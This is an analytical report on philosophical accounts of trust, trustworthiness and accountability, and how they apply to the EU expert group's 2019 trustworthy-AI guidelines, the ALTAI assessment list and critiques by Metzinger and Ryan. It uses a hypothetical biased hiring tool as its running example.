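# What "trustworthy AI" frameworks ask people to trust: the system, its developer or the institutions around it

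## What trust, trustworthiness and accountability mean

Governments, standards bodies and technology companies use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people can safely and fairly depend on. An expert group convened by the European Union made the phrase prominent in its 2019 guidelines, and lawmakers and standards writers have since used it in risk frameworks, statutes and technical standards. Philosophers and management scholars have argued for decades over what "trustworthy" means. Their arguments matter for policy because a promise of trustworthy AI could mean that the software works, that the company selling it behaves decently, or that somebody competent is checking both.

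An invented case helps to keep these apart. A large employer buys an AI tool from a software vendor to screen job applications. The tool scores each application, and the employer's recruiters read only those above a cut-off. It gives low scores to people, mostly women, who have spent several years out of paid work to care for children, although the gap has no bearing on how well they would do the job. One of these women receives a rejection. She did not choose the tool, has no contract with the vendor, and may not know that software scored her application. In AI policy, the vendor is called the developer ("provider" in EU law), the employer is the deployer, and she is an affected person.

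### Trust and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Ideally the people we trust are trustworthy, but there is no guarantee that they are.

People usually trust one another only to do particular things. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A few think "A trusts B" is more basic, because a baby trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. Whichever side is right, the three-place form is more useful for policy, because nobody can say whether the screening tool is trustworthy without specifying who is trusting it and what they are trusting it to do. The employer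 may be right to trust it to save the recruiters' time, although the applicant would be wrong to trust it to judge her fairly.

Most later philosophers take their account of how trust differs from mere reliance, or at least their starting point, from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. Baier imagines a local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. The customers may keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go. They count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They no longer trust the people around them, because they now depend on fear and self-interest instead of good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, did not trust him in this sense either. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed,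 but he would not have let them down, because his habits were never directed at them.

Trust is usually distinguished from reliance by whether we can be betrayed, since a person or thing we merely rely on can only disappoint us. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that to rely on something happening is to plan on it, and a person can do that despite real doubts.

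Good will is a weak basis for an account of trust. We trust strangers without supposing that they feel kindly towards us. Holton objects that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The philosopher Karen Jones once defended a version of Baier's view but gave it up because "good will" is too narrow if it means friendly feeling and explains very little if it covers any positive motive. The screening case raises a further problem, since nobody at the vendor has heard of the applicant, and it is not clear that a company can feel kindly towards anyone. Baier later said that her account does not easily cover organisations, as the philosopher Katherine Hawley notes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017).

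### Commitment in place of good will

Hawley had proposed an alternative in a 2014 paper, *Trust, Distrust and Commitment*. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch to work and you eat the leftovers. If one day there are none, you go hungry but have no complaint, because she never committed to feeding you. Now suppose the two of you eat together regularly, she tells you what she plans to bring tomorrow, and you say you are looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, you can reasonably expect an apology because she had made a commitment, even though her feelings about you may be the same in both cases.

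*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes Hawley's definition of trust, on which trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet that commitment. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley gives an example in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (2015): if she trusts a colleague to remind her of a meeting and feels cross when no reminder comes, the fault is her own, because the colleague had no obligation to remind her.

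Commitments in this sense include promises, but they can also be implicit or come with a role. You can trust someone to keep a promise made to somebody else. In another of Hawley's cases, a friend promises your daughter a lift home from a party, and you rely on that promise and drink several glasses of wine. The vendor's contract is with the employer, but if the vendor has assured the employer that its tool treats men and women alike, the applicant can likewise trust the vendor to have honoured that assurance, and she has a grievance if it has not.

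However, she can do so only if she knows about the assurance. An applicant who has never heard of the tool has no beliefs about what its vendor undertook to do, so by Hawley's definition she neither trusts nor distrusts the vendor, even though she is exposed to it. Baier allowed that trust can be unconscious, but she also thought that proper trust should survive both parties' learning of it. The applicant's dependence seems unlikely to pass that test.

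The commitment account suggests that laws and published principles can give people something to trust or distrust a company about, by creating commitments or making vague ones definite. The same applies to public bodies. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues that in judging officials, what commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them matter more than whether they are motivated to serve our particular interests. On this view, a regulator has to do what its office commits it to, whether or not it cares about a particular applicant.

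Hawley's definition needs a repair. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* describes a shopper, Hilary, who knows that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas but buys from a local store because she likes to support local business. She believes the retailer has committed to deliver on time but does not rely on it to do so, so the definition implies that she distrusts it, which is clearly false. The paper therefore counts a failure to rely as distrust only when it comes from doubts about the other party. People can make the opposite mistake about AI by inferring trust from use alone. Someone may apply for a job through a screening tool just because she needs the work, and applying shows no more trust in the tool than the customers of Baier's shop showed in the people around them.

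### What makes a party worth trusting

Management researchers asked a more practical question, why one person at work trusts another. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. They trace trust to the truster's general readiness to trust and to three qualities of the other party.

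Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a manager may trust a gifted analyst with the numbers but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means adhering to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Without that last condition, a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would score highly on integrity. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, her staff can predict her reaction and so will not bring her any. The three qualities can vary independently and each comes in degrees, so Mayer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a continuum.

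The vendor would meet the criteria on this list unevenly. Its engineers may be very able. Any benevolence it has is probably towards the employers who pay it, and it has no relationship with applicants that could lead it to care about them. Its integrity is hard to judge from outside. A technical test of the tool, such as a comparison of its error rates for men and women, is evidence of the vendor's ability but only weak evidence of its benevolence or integrity.

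Ability is a technical matter, but it carries moral weight as the other two do. Hawley points out that untrustworthy people are often honest. Some are too nice to refuse a request and so miss every deadline, and others sincerely overestimate their skills. A vendor that believes its tool is fair, and sells it as fair without having checked, is untrustworthy in the same way. Hawley also describes an opposite vice, over-caution, in people who avoid breaking their word by never committing themselves to anything. A vendor whose terms of sale disclaim every use of the product does the same, and leaves the applicant with nothing to trust it for.

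Mayer and colleagues' model includes the three qualities as the truster perceives them. That is right for a theory of why people trust, but it means a company could raise trust by improving its reputation without changing its conduct.

### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a TEDx talk at the Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She thinks the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and no one else.

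People sometimes trust what is untrustworthy or distrust what is trustworthy, and O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) gives an example of each. Investors, some of them professionals, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Parents in Britain and Germany refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles. Either mistake could happen with hiring software. Applicants might welcome a biased tool because it looks impartial, or avoid a well-tested one because they dislike the idea of a machine reading their applications.

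Opinion polls do not settle which is happening. A 2007 British survey cited by O'Neill found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These figures measure attitudes towards whole professions, not whether a given doctor deserves trust, and badly misinformed respondents could have given the same answers. Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to get, partly because people who are untrustworthy have good reason to hide it.

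O'Neill argues that people need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, about a particular party and a particular claim, in a form they can use. When they deal with strangers and experts, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a guarantee, a brand name or an audit. Much of this evidence is not in a form they can use. She describes patients signing consent forms that they cannot understand. The form may protect the hospital from liability, and the doctor may be trustworthy, but nothing in the form helps the patient decide whether to trust him. A forty-page statistical audit of the screening tool could likewise be sound and give the applicant just as little help.

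### Accountability

Audits are part of accountability, which policy texts often conflate with trust and trustworthiness. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

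Accountability in the strict sense is thus a mechanism by which a forum can hold someone to account, rather than an attitude or a quality of character. A company can deserve trust without answering to anyone, and a court can make a dishonest company pay. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from a looser sense of the word, in which accountability is a virtue, a good quality in an official or an organisation. A vendor that advertises its commitment to accountability is usually claiming the virtue, but the rejected applicant needs the mechanism, with a forum that will hear her and an actor that cannot refer her to somebody else.

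Accountability can still support trust indirectly. O'Neill says it should create incentives for good conduct and give outsiders evidence for deciding whether to trust. A scheme can do one without the other, or neither, as when schools teach to the test because inspectors count exam passes. She finds it striking that polls have generally reported declining trust over the same decades in which accountability grew more elaborate, and she is astonished at how little anyone has investigated this. The timing does not show that audits reduced trust, but it does count against the assumption that more checking will produce more trust.

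There is another reason to doubt that assumption. Trust means leaving the other party some freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if you lend someone your car to drive home and then follow them the whole way to make sure they do, you have stopped trusting them. Close inspection replaces trust in the party being inspected, but it cannot replace trust altogether, because someone has to trust the inspector. In a lecture text hosted by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill says that elaborate measures to make people keep their agreements "must, in the end, be backed by" trust, and that the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. If the screening tool were audited, the applicant could worry less about the vendor, but she would then have to consider whether to trust the auditor.

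### What the applicant could be trusting

She has, then, several candidates for the B in "A trusts B to do X", and the X changes with each.

The applicant might count on the system itself to score her application on its merits. Some philosophers deny that anyone can properly trust a machine, though nobody denies that we can rely on one. She might trust the developer, here the vendor, to have tested the tool on people like her and told the employer what it found. The employer is the deployer. It chose the tool, set the cut-off and decided that no recruiter would look at applications below it, so a good part of what happened to her was its doing, whatever the software contributed. An auditor or regulator might also have committed itself to examining such tools and acting on what it finds. Finally, she might trust the whole arrangement of technology, people, organisations, rules and oversight,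 which scholars call a socio-technical system. She would then expect someone in it to catch and correct a mistake, without needing to know who.

Four of the five are organisations or contain them, and philosophers disagree about whether organisations can be trustworthy in the full sense. Jones thought they could. She held that only things with wills can receive trust, and she counted firms and government bodies among them. Hawley came to doubt that the concept of trustworthiness is useful for organisations. She argues that we need it for individuals because other people have no general duty to be reliable in every respect that matters to us, and we use it to mark out the respects in which they do. We can simply demand reliability from public institutions, at least. She compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine, whose designers, operators and maintainers answer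 for its accuracy without having to vouch for the reading personally. If it misleads us, we can resent those people without knowing their names, much as we resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door but not the wind for blowing litter into the garden.

Hawley does not regard these arguments as conclusive, and most of them concern what organisations say more than what they do. They also support the case for a private vendor less than for a public regulator, because she is more certain about what we may demand from public bodies. The dispute affects what evidence people need. If reliability is all that anyone can ask of an organisation, a good record of performance is enough. If organisations can also betray people, their motives and commitments matter too, and a record of performance will not reveal those. Hawley also accepts that sometimes no individual is to blame and people can only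 be angry at a badly built structure. A rejected applicant might be in that position if the vendor built what its customer ordered, the employer followed the manual, and the auditor tested what its contract specified.

Guidelines, frameworks, laws and standards differ considerably in which of these candidates they focus on. They can be compared on four questions: what the text calls trustworthy, whom it gives duties, what evidence counts and who produces it, and who answers for failure. The answers need not all point to the same candidate. A text could call the tool trustworthy, put the duties on the vendor, accept the vendor's own test results as evidence, and leave open who owes the rejected woman an explanation.

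## The EU expert group's guidelines of 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a committee of outside experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy and investment. The group presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, and the Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) has the full text and a summary. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the EU later drew on them in its AI Act. They are hard to apply because their definition of trustworthiness is much broader than the list of requirements that follows it.

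### How the group wrote them

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the lawyer Nathalie Smuha (2019), describes how the group worked. Smuha had coordinated the group for the Commission and defends its guidelines, so her account is more useful for understanding the procedure than for judging the result.

The 52 members chosen by the Commission came from 28 countries and included academics, company representatives and people from civil society. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists members from Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus, and from the consumer organisation BEUC, the European Trade Union Confederation and the digital rights group Access Now.

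The group met in person nine times before adopting the text by consensus. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. This is limited evidence of agreement, because according to the first page, not every member agreed with every statement. One signatory, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, soon attacked the idea of trustworthy machines in the press.

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments during a six-week consultation. Members argued until the last hour of the last meeting about the risks of artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn any intellectual task a person can. Smuha recalls that opinions on the most contested points often did not divide by whether members came from industry, academia or civil society.

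The group made other changes more easily. The draft had aimed at trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but commenters thought the framework should cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. They also asked what to do when principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. An organisation that can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. This is a firm rule for a voluntary text, although the organisation itself decides what is acceptable.

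### From two components to three

In the draft guidelines, trustworthy AI had two components, technical robustness and "ethical purpose". The latter combined respect for fundamental rights, compliance with regulation, and respect for core principles and values. Commenters objected that the draft mixed law with ethics and could seem to invite "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the final version has three components. Trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust.

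The group considered each component necessary but not sufficient. The screening tool, for example, might resist tampering and give the same application the same score every time, yet still mark people down for a career gap. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) adds that the components belong to different domains of governance and need different kinds of management. A court can rule on whether the tool breaks discrimination law and an engineer can test whether it is reliable, but nobody has comparable authority to declare it ethical.

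The group limited its guidance to the ethical and robust components and assumed that everyone would obey the law. This was reasonable, since the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, but it left out lawfulness, the only one of the three components backed by courts and penalties.

It is less clear what the three adjectives describe. In the European Commission's summary, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Smuha applies the same words to "the actors and processes involved in AI systems". In the AI HLEG draft, developers, deployers and users of AI were supposed to have an ethical purpose. If "ethical" describes the screening tool, a study of its scores might show whether the tool is ethical. If it describes the vendor, somebody also has to find out how the vendor behaved, for instance whether its engineers noticed the low scores for people with career gaps and released the tool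 anyway.

### How the definition of trust changed

The draft did not define trust. Its glossary, which the group described as incomplete, had an entry for "trustworthy AI" but none for "trust". One sentence said that trust in AI includes trust in the technology, through the way people build and use it; trust in the rules, laws and norms that govern it; or trust in the business and public governance models behind AI products and their makers. The list was already fairly broad, but the "or" left unclear whether trustworthy AI needed all three.

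Some commenters had a more basic objection, that trust belongs to relationships between people, so it makes no sense to attribute it to a machine. According to Smuha, the group answered them in a paragraph of the final text. It wrote that trust in AI concerns the qualities of socio-technical systems as well as the properties of the technology. It compared AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where it is "the system in its overall context that may or may not engender trust". Trustworthy AI therefore requires "the trustworthiness of all actors and processes" in that context, throughout the system's life cycle.

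The comparison with aviation works well. Few passengers could judge whether a wing is sound, but they board because they expect the airline to maintain the aircraft, the pilots to know their job and an authority to ground the fleet if a fault appears.

A footnote in the guidelines lists what a socio-technical system includes: people, companies and state actors; infrastructure, software and protocols; standards, laws and governance; and oversight mechanisms, auditing procedures and incentive structures. For the screening tool, this would cover every party that the rejected applicant might trust, including the vendor, the employer and its recruiters, the body that enforces equality law, and any auditor. It would also cover equality law itself and incentives such as a bonus that rewards a manager for filling posts quickly.

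The definition is broad enough to include incentive structures, which have no integrity and make no commitments, so they cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can. The group also left open how the trustworthiness of the whole depends on that of its parts. Suppose an honest vendor sells a well-tested tool to an employer who sets a reckless cut-off. The phrase "all actors" implies that this is not trustworthy AI, because the employer has failed, but the vendor will still want to call its product trustworthy.

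Two smaller edits point the same way as the new paragraph. The draft called trust a prerequisite for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI, and the final text changes this to trustworthiness. In the next sentence, which says what must be demonstrably worthy of trust, the group added "and the human beings behind them" after "AI systems". Onora O'Neill would presumably welcome the change from trust to trustworthiness, but the new wording is odd as a factual claim, because organisations can deploy untrustworthy systems, as the employer in the screening case has done.

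The glossary in the final guidelines also defines trust, following an article by Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang, as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, as a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or as both. The first three beliefs correspond to the qualities in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model. Benevolence and integrity do not describe software well, and the group seems to have recognized this, since it conceded that trust is "usually not a property ascribed to machines". It then stressed that it is important to be able to trust that AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and to extend such trust to all the people and processes involved.

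This nearly separates reliance on a system from trust in the people behind it. However, the group wrote "trust" where it meant "trustworthiness", since the definition it had just quoted makes trust an attitude, not a property of what is trusted.

### Seven requirements for "AI systems"

The practical part of the guidelines is narrower than the definition. Their second chapter contains seven requirements that, in the European Commission's words, "AI systems should meet in order to be deemed trustworthy".

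The draft had ten requirements. The group reduced them to seven mainly by combining privacy with data governance, safety with robustness, design for all with non-discrimination, and respect for human autonomy with human oversight. Societal and environmental well-being became a separate requirement.

The table below lists the main topics under each requirement. The classification in the right-hand column is this report's, not the expert group's. "System" means that testing the software could settle most of the requirement. "Organisation" means that someone would have to examine how the developer or deployer behaves, and "surroundings" means that they would have to examine the wider society.

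| Requirement | Main topics | What it mainly tests (author's sorting) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed choice, human oversight | Organisation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, fall-back plans, accuracy, reliability | System |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, data quality, access to data | Organisation |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, communication | System and organisation |
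| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | System and organisation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | Surroundings |
| Accountability | Audit, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Organisation |

Much of the requirement for human agency and oversight depends on the deployer. The group distinguished three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can step in at every decision. With a human on the loop, a person can step in during design and then monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether and when to use it. The screening tool might support all three, but the employer's cut-off left no human in the loop for the rejected applicant. A test of the tool would not have revealed this.

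Robustness is the requirement that most clearly tests the system itself. An engineer could run thousands of past applications through the tool, measure how often it is wrong and check whether it scores the same application consistently. Only the fall-back plan depends heavily on people, because somebody may have to take over when the software fails.

The privacy and data governance requirement mostly concerns the conduct of whoever holds the job applications. It covers who may open them and whether anyone checked the quality of past hiring records before the vendor trained its tool on them.

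Engineers can build traceability into the software by having it record the data and steps that led to an output. But under transparency, the European Commission also lists transparent business models and explanations that suit the person concerned. The applicant needs someone to tell her that software scored her application and why it scored badly.

The fairness requirement is similar. Comparing the scores of applicants with and without career gaps would expose the tool's bias. But the requirement also calls for involving stakeholders throughout the system's life, and no test of the software could show whether the vendor consulted parents returning to work.

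Societal and environmental well-being covers effects on society, the environment and future generations. If every large employer in a region bought the tool, people with career gaps could struggle to find work at all, even though one employer's use of it might look harmless by this standard.

The Commission's summary states that mechanisms "should be put in place to ensure responsibility and accountability", but it does not specify who should do this. It also calls for auditability and for adequate, accessible redress. Software can support an audit by keeping logs, but redress requires a person or institution to hear complaints and pay compensation.

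So although the group worded all seven as requirements for systems, only robustness is mainly a test of the system itself. A vendor can therefore advertise "trustworthy AI" based on technical tests, even though most of the requirements depend on what the vendor and its customers do.

In the definition, outside institutions such as laws, standards and oversight bodies were part of what had to be trustworthy. The second chapter instead presents them as methods for meeting the requirements, alongside codes of conduct and certification. The group thought certification could help people who cannot judge an AI system for themselves, but warned that a certificate never replaces responsibility. None of the seven requirements concerns whether a regulator has enough staff to investigate the screening tool, or whether a certifier depends on the vendor for its income. The European Commission singled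 out the requirements for support in a policy communication published the same day, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

### The assessment list

The third chapter turns the requirements into questions for organisations to answer about their own systems. The group had wanted to test the list before publishing it, and the AI HLEG draft named four test cases: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The group ran out of time, so it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot instead, from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with an online survey and in-depth interviews.

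The AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the revised list published on 17 July 2020, reports that more than 350 participants took part. ALTAI is shorter than the 2019 list and separates legal obligations from recommendations more clearly. The next table gives questions from each version, some shortened. The sorting is again the author's.

| Question | Version | What it mainly tests (author's sorting) |
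|---|---|---|
| "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" | Draft, 2018 | Organisation |
| Is the data representative enough? | Draft, 2018 | System |
| Can outsiders audit the system if it affects fundamental rights? | Guidelines, 2019 | Surroundings and organisation |
| Do mechanisms for redress exist in case of harm? | Guidelines, 2019 | Organisation |
| Did you identify possible threats to the AI system? | ALTAI, 2020 | System |
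| "Did you inform end-users and subjects of existing or potential risks?" | ALTAI, 2020 | Organisation |

The expert group's draft list opened with a question about who is accountable, but the group dropped it from the final list. The question about redress is a poor substitute, because a vendor can truthfully say it has a complaints procedure without naming anyone responsible for the tool.

Many of ALTAI's questions begin with "Did you". That wording partly corrects the mismatch in the requirements, because it makes the organisation answer for its own conduct even on technical matters. It also means that most answers describe a procedure. When asked whether it has a process for continuously measuring and assessing risks, the vendor could honestly say yes even if that process had never looked at career gaps.

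*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI. It warns that a plain yes or no is not enough and that designers should explain why they chose one safeguard over another. Some questions require expertise in fundamental rights and others in cybersecurity, so the AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team of developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The team may include outsiders, but the suggested list omits people whom the system will assess.

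ALTAI does not require anyone to check an organisation's answers. Its web version uses them to produce recommendations and a chart of how well the organisation believes it meets each requirement. The results are confidential to the organisation. The expert group guarantees nothing about any system assessed with ALTAI and accepts no liability for losses from relying on the results. The draft had promised a mechanism for organisations to endorse the guidelines formally, but *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (Inside Global Tech, 2020) reported that in July 2020 there was still no self-certification scheme for companies to signal that they followed the list.

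Keeping a company's answers private is defensible in a tool for self-improvement, since the company may then answer more candidly. But the AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes a trustworthy approach as the foundation on which people "using or affected by AI systems can trust" their design, development and use. An affected person cannot base her trust on a chart she will never see, and even if she saw it, the chart would show the vendor's assessment of itself.

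Some teams publish their charts anyway. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical backgrounds used the web tool to assess the trustworthiness of an industrial AI system. The system scored highest on privacy and data governance. It scored lowest on human agency and oversight and on societal and environmental well-being, but the tool produced no recommendations for either. The paper suggests this may reflect known limitations of ALTAI. Such a chart may be useful to the team, but it is weak evidence for an outsider because it depends on the team's own answers.

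Reports from users are more favourable. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, an EU-funded project on technology for older people, found the list reliable and easy to use. It also describes another study in which researchers were unsure whether ALTAI's definitions covered their work and asked for a shared collection of examples. This is evidence that ALTAI helps teams think about their systems. Showing that it makes systems more trustworthy would require different evidence, such as an independent comparison of systems developed with and without the list.

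### What trust was meant to achieve

The group wanted trust partly for economic reasons. It wrote in the AI HLEG draft that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake" of AI, which would make Europe more competitive. It hoped to develop "a unique brand of AI" and to make Europe a leader in ethical technology. The final text keeps the warning that people may be reluctant to use AI that is not worthy of trust, and ALTAI's stated purposes include "responsible competitiveness". The group cited no evidence for its claim that trustworthiness leads to trust and uptake.

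The guidelines' other purpose was to protect people. They start from fundamental rights, and the draft advised paying particular attention to vulnerable groups and to unequal relationships, such as those between employers and employees.

The two purposes fit together when the person at risk is also the customer. An airline that frightens its passengers loses money, so it has a commercial reason to be safe and to prove it. In hiring, the customer is the employer, which may be happy with a tool that saves its recruiters weeks of reading. The vendor can sell many copies even if no applicant trusts the tool. A rejected applicant isn't a customer the vendor could lose, so commercial pressure to earn trust gives her little protection unless the employer fears a lawsuit or a scandal.

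Companies could ignore the voluntary guidelines without penalty, so the group had to give them a reason to follow them. It would therefore be unfair to treat the talk of competitiveness as a cover for industry's interests. Smuha adds that the group wanted practical guidance so that signing up would not become an empty public relations exercise. The group evidently did not expect the market alone to make AI trustworthy. Two months after the guidelines, its policy recommendations called on the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

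### The guidelines and the rejected applicant

Under the guidelines' definition, the hiring tool would count as trustworthy AI only if everyone involved with it deserved trust, including the employer who set the cut-off. But the seven requirements apply to the AI system, and a vendor could claim to meet them by assessing its product before any employer had chosen a cut-off.

Under the guidelines, developers should apply the requirements when they design and build a system, and deployers should make sure that the systems they use meet them. End-users and the wider public should learn about the requirements and be able to ask organisations to uphold them. These duties are voluntary for the vendor and the employer, and the applicant can ask the two companies to fulfil them only if she knows that the tool exists.

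The evidence would mainly be the companies' own answers to the assessment list. Because hiring affects the right to non-discrimination, the tool should also be open to independent audit, but the guidelines do not require anyone to commission an audit or show her the result.

The guidelines call for accessible redress when the tool fails, but they set up no forum to hear her complaint and do not say which company should provide the redress. Any claim she could enforce would come from discrimination or data protection law, which the guidelines do not change. The draft said that in a case of discrimination "an explanation and apology might be at least as important" as money. If the employer blamed the vendor's scores and the vendor blamed the employer's cut-off, the guidelines would not settle which of them owed her that apology.

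## Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Within days of the guidelines' release, Thomas Metzinger, who had signed them, attacked them in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He thought they were the best text on the subject in the world, but he was not proud of them. He called their guiding idea, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also thought the phrase served a marketing strategy, and described it as "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints parts of his article.

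*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes the line about the bedtime story and separates criticism of the concept from criticism of the story. Either criticism could be right without the other, since a company can sell a coherent idea cynically and a committee with no commercial motive can get a concept wrong.

### The marketing claim

The evidence for the marketing claim comes mostly from people close to the group. Times Higher Education reported that Metzinger told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay regulation. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text, agreed with him the day after the release. Smuha's recollection that opinions often did not divide between industry and academia is evidence against the claim. So is the group's later call for the EU to consider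 binding rules, since a group trying to delay regulation would be unlikely to make it.

Metzinger's complaint seems to have been about marketing with too little substance behind it, as he did not object to selling trustworthy technology as such. In *Warum das EU-Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz enttäuscht*, published in Der Tagesspiegel, Coeckelbergh and Metzinger (2020) explained why the Commission's next policy paper disappointed them, but praised it for keeping the ideal of trustworthiness. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right and said that ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe a selling point against American and Chinese rivals.

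To link his two claims, he gave the example of an untrustworthy company or government that could use good, robust AI to behave unethically more effectively. An employer that wanted to keep mothers out of its workforce could do so faster with a screening tool that never malfunctioned. This is a good reason to ask about the employer as well as the tool, but it does not show that "trustworthy machine" is a meaningless phrase.

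### Ryan's argument

*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do something, whatever their reasons. On the affective account, a version of Baier's good-will view that Karen Jones once defended, the truster also expects the other party to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the normative account, the truster expects the other party to do what they ought to do, and can blame them if they don't.

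The accounts share three components and divide over two more.

| Component of trust | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it, on Ryan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truster is confident that the other will act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The truster believes the other is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The truster is vulnerable to the other | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
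| The other could betray the truster | Not required | Yes | Yes | No |
| The other has the right motive | Not required | Good will | Commitment to the relationship | No |

Ryan's argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only something that people can trust, as opposed to merely rely on, can be worthy of trust.
2. Trust requires a party that could betray the truster, and that acts either from good will or from a commitment for which it can be held responsible.
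3. AI systems have no good will and cannot be held responsible.
4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) explains that critics of this kind think it is a category mistake to call AI either trustworthy or untrustworthy, like giving colours to numbers.

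The second premise depends on rejecting the rational account, and Ryan gives several reasons to reject it. One example, from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but if they know why he behaves well, they do not trust him. Ryan also borrows two points from O'Neill. People sometimes trust those with a poor record, as they must when they make peace with a former enemy. Competent people who have the same evidence should agree about whether someone is reliable, but they need not agree about whether to trust that person.

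These examples show that trust often involves more than prediction, but it may still be correct to use "trust" to mean a confident prediction. A defender of the rational account can therefore accept all the examples without giving up the account.

For the third premise, Ryan argues that engineers may program an AI system to have something like motives, but nothing matters to it because it cannot feel satisfaction or suffering. He discusses a case imagined by the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which Tavani's self-driving car of the future has a robot chauffeur. The robot will not drive through a red light even though Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its program left it no alternative.

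The appeal to feelings is too broad for policy purposes. A company may not have feelings either, so an argument that people cannot trust the screening tool because it lacks good will might also apply to its vendor and the regulator. Responsibility is a better way to distinguish the tool from these organisations, because the rejected applicant can complain about the vendor and a court can make the vendor pay, but nobody can hold the tool responsible. Ryan denies only that people can trust the technology organisations use, and leaves open whether they can trust the organisations.

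Ryan applies the same test to networks of people and software. Users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms to work and trust the company to deal with fraud. Tavani and Jeff Buechner had suggested that trust in such a network might extend to the artificial agents in it. They compared this trust to the resentment a passenger can feel toward an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that the example counts against them, because if the passenger trusts the airline and not its individual staff, there is no reason to single out its software as something she trusts.

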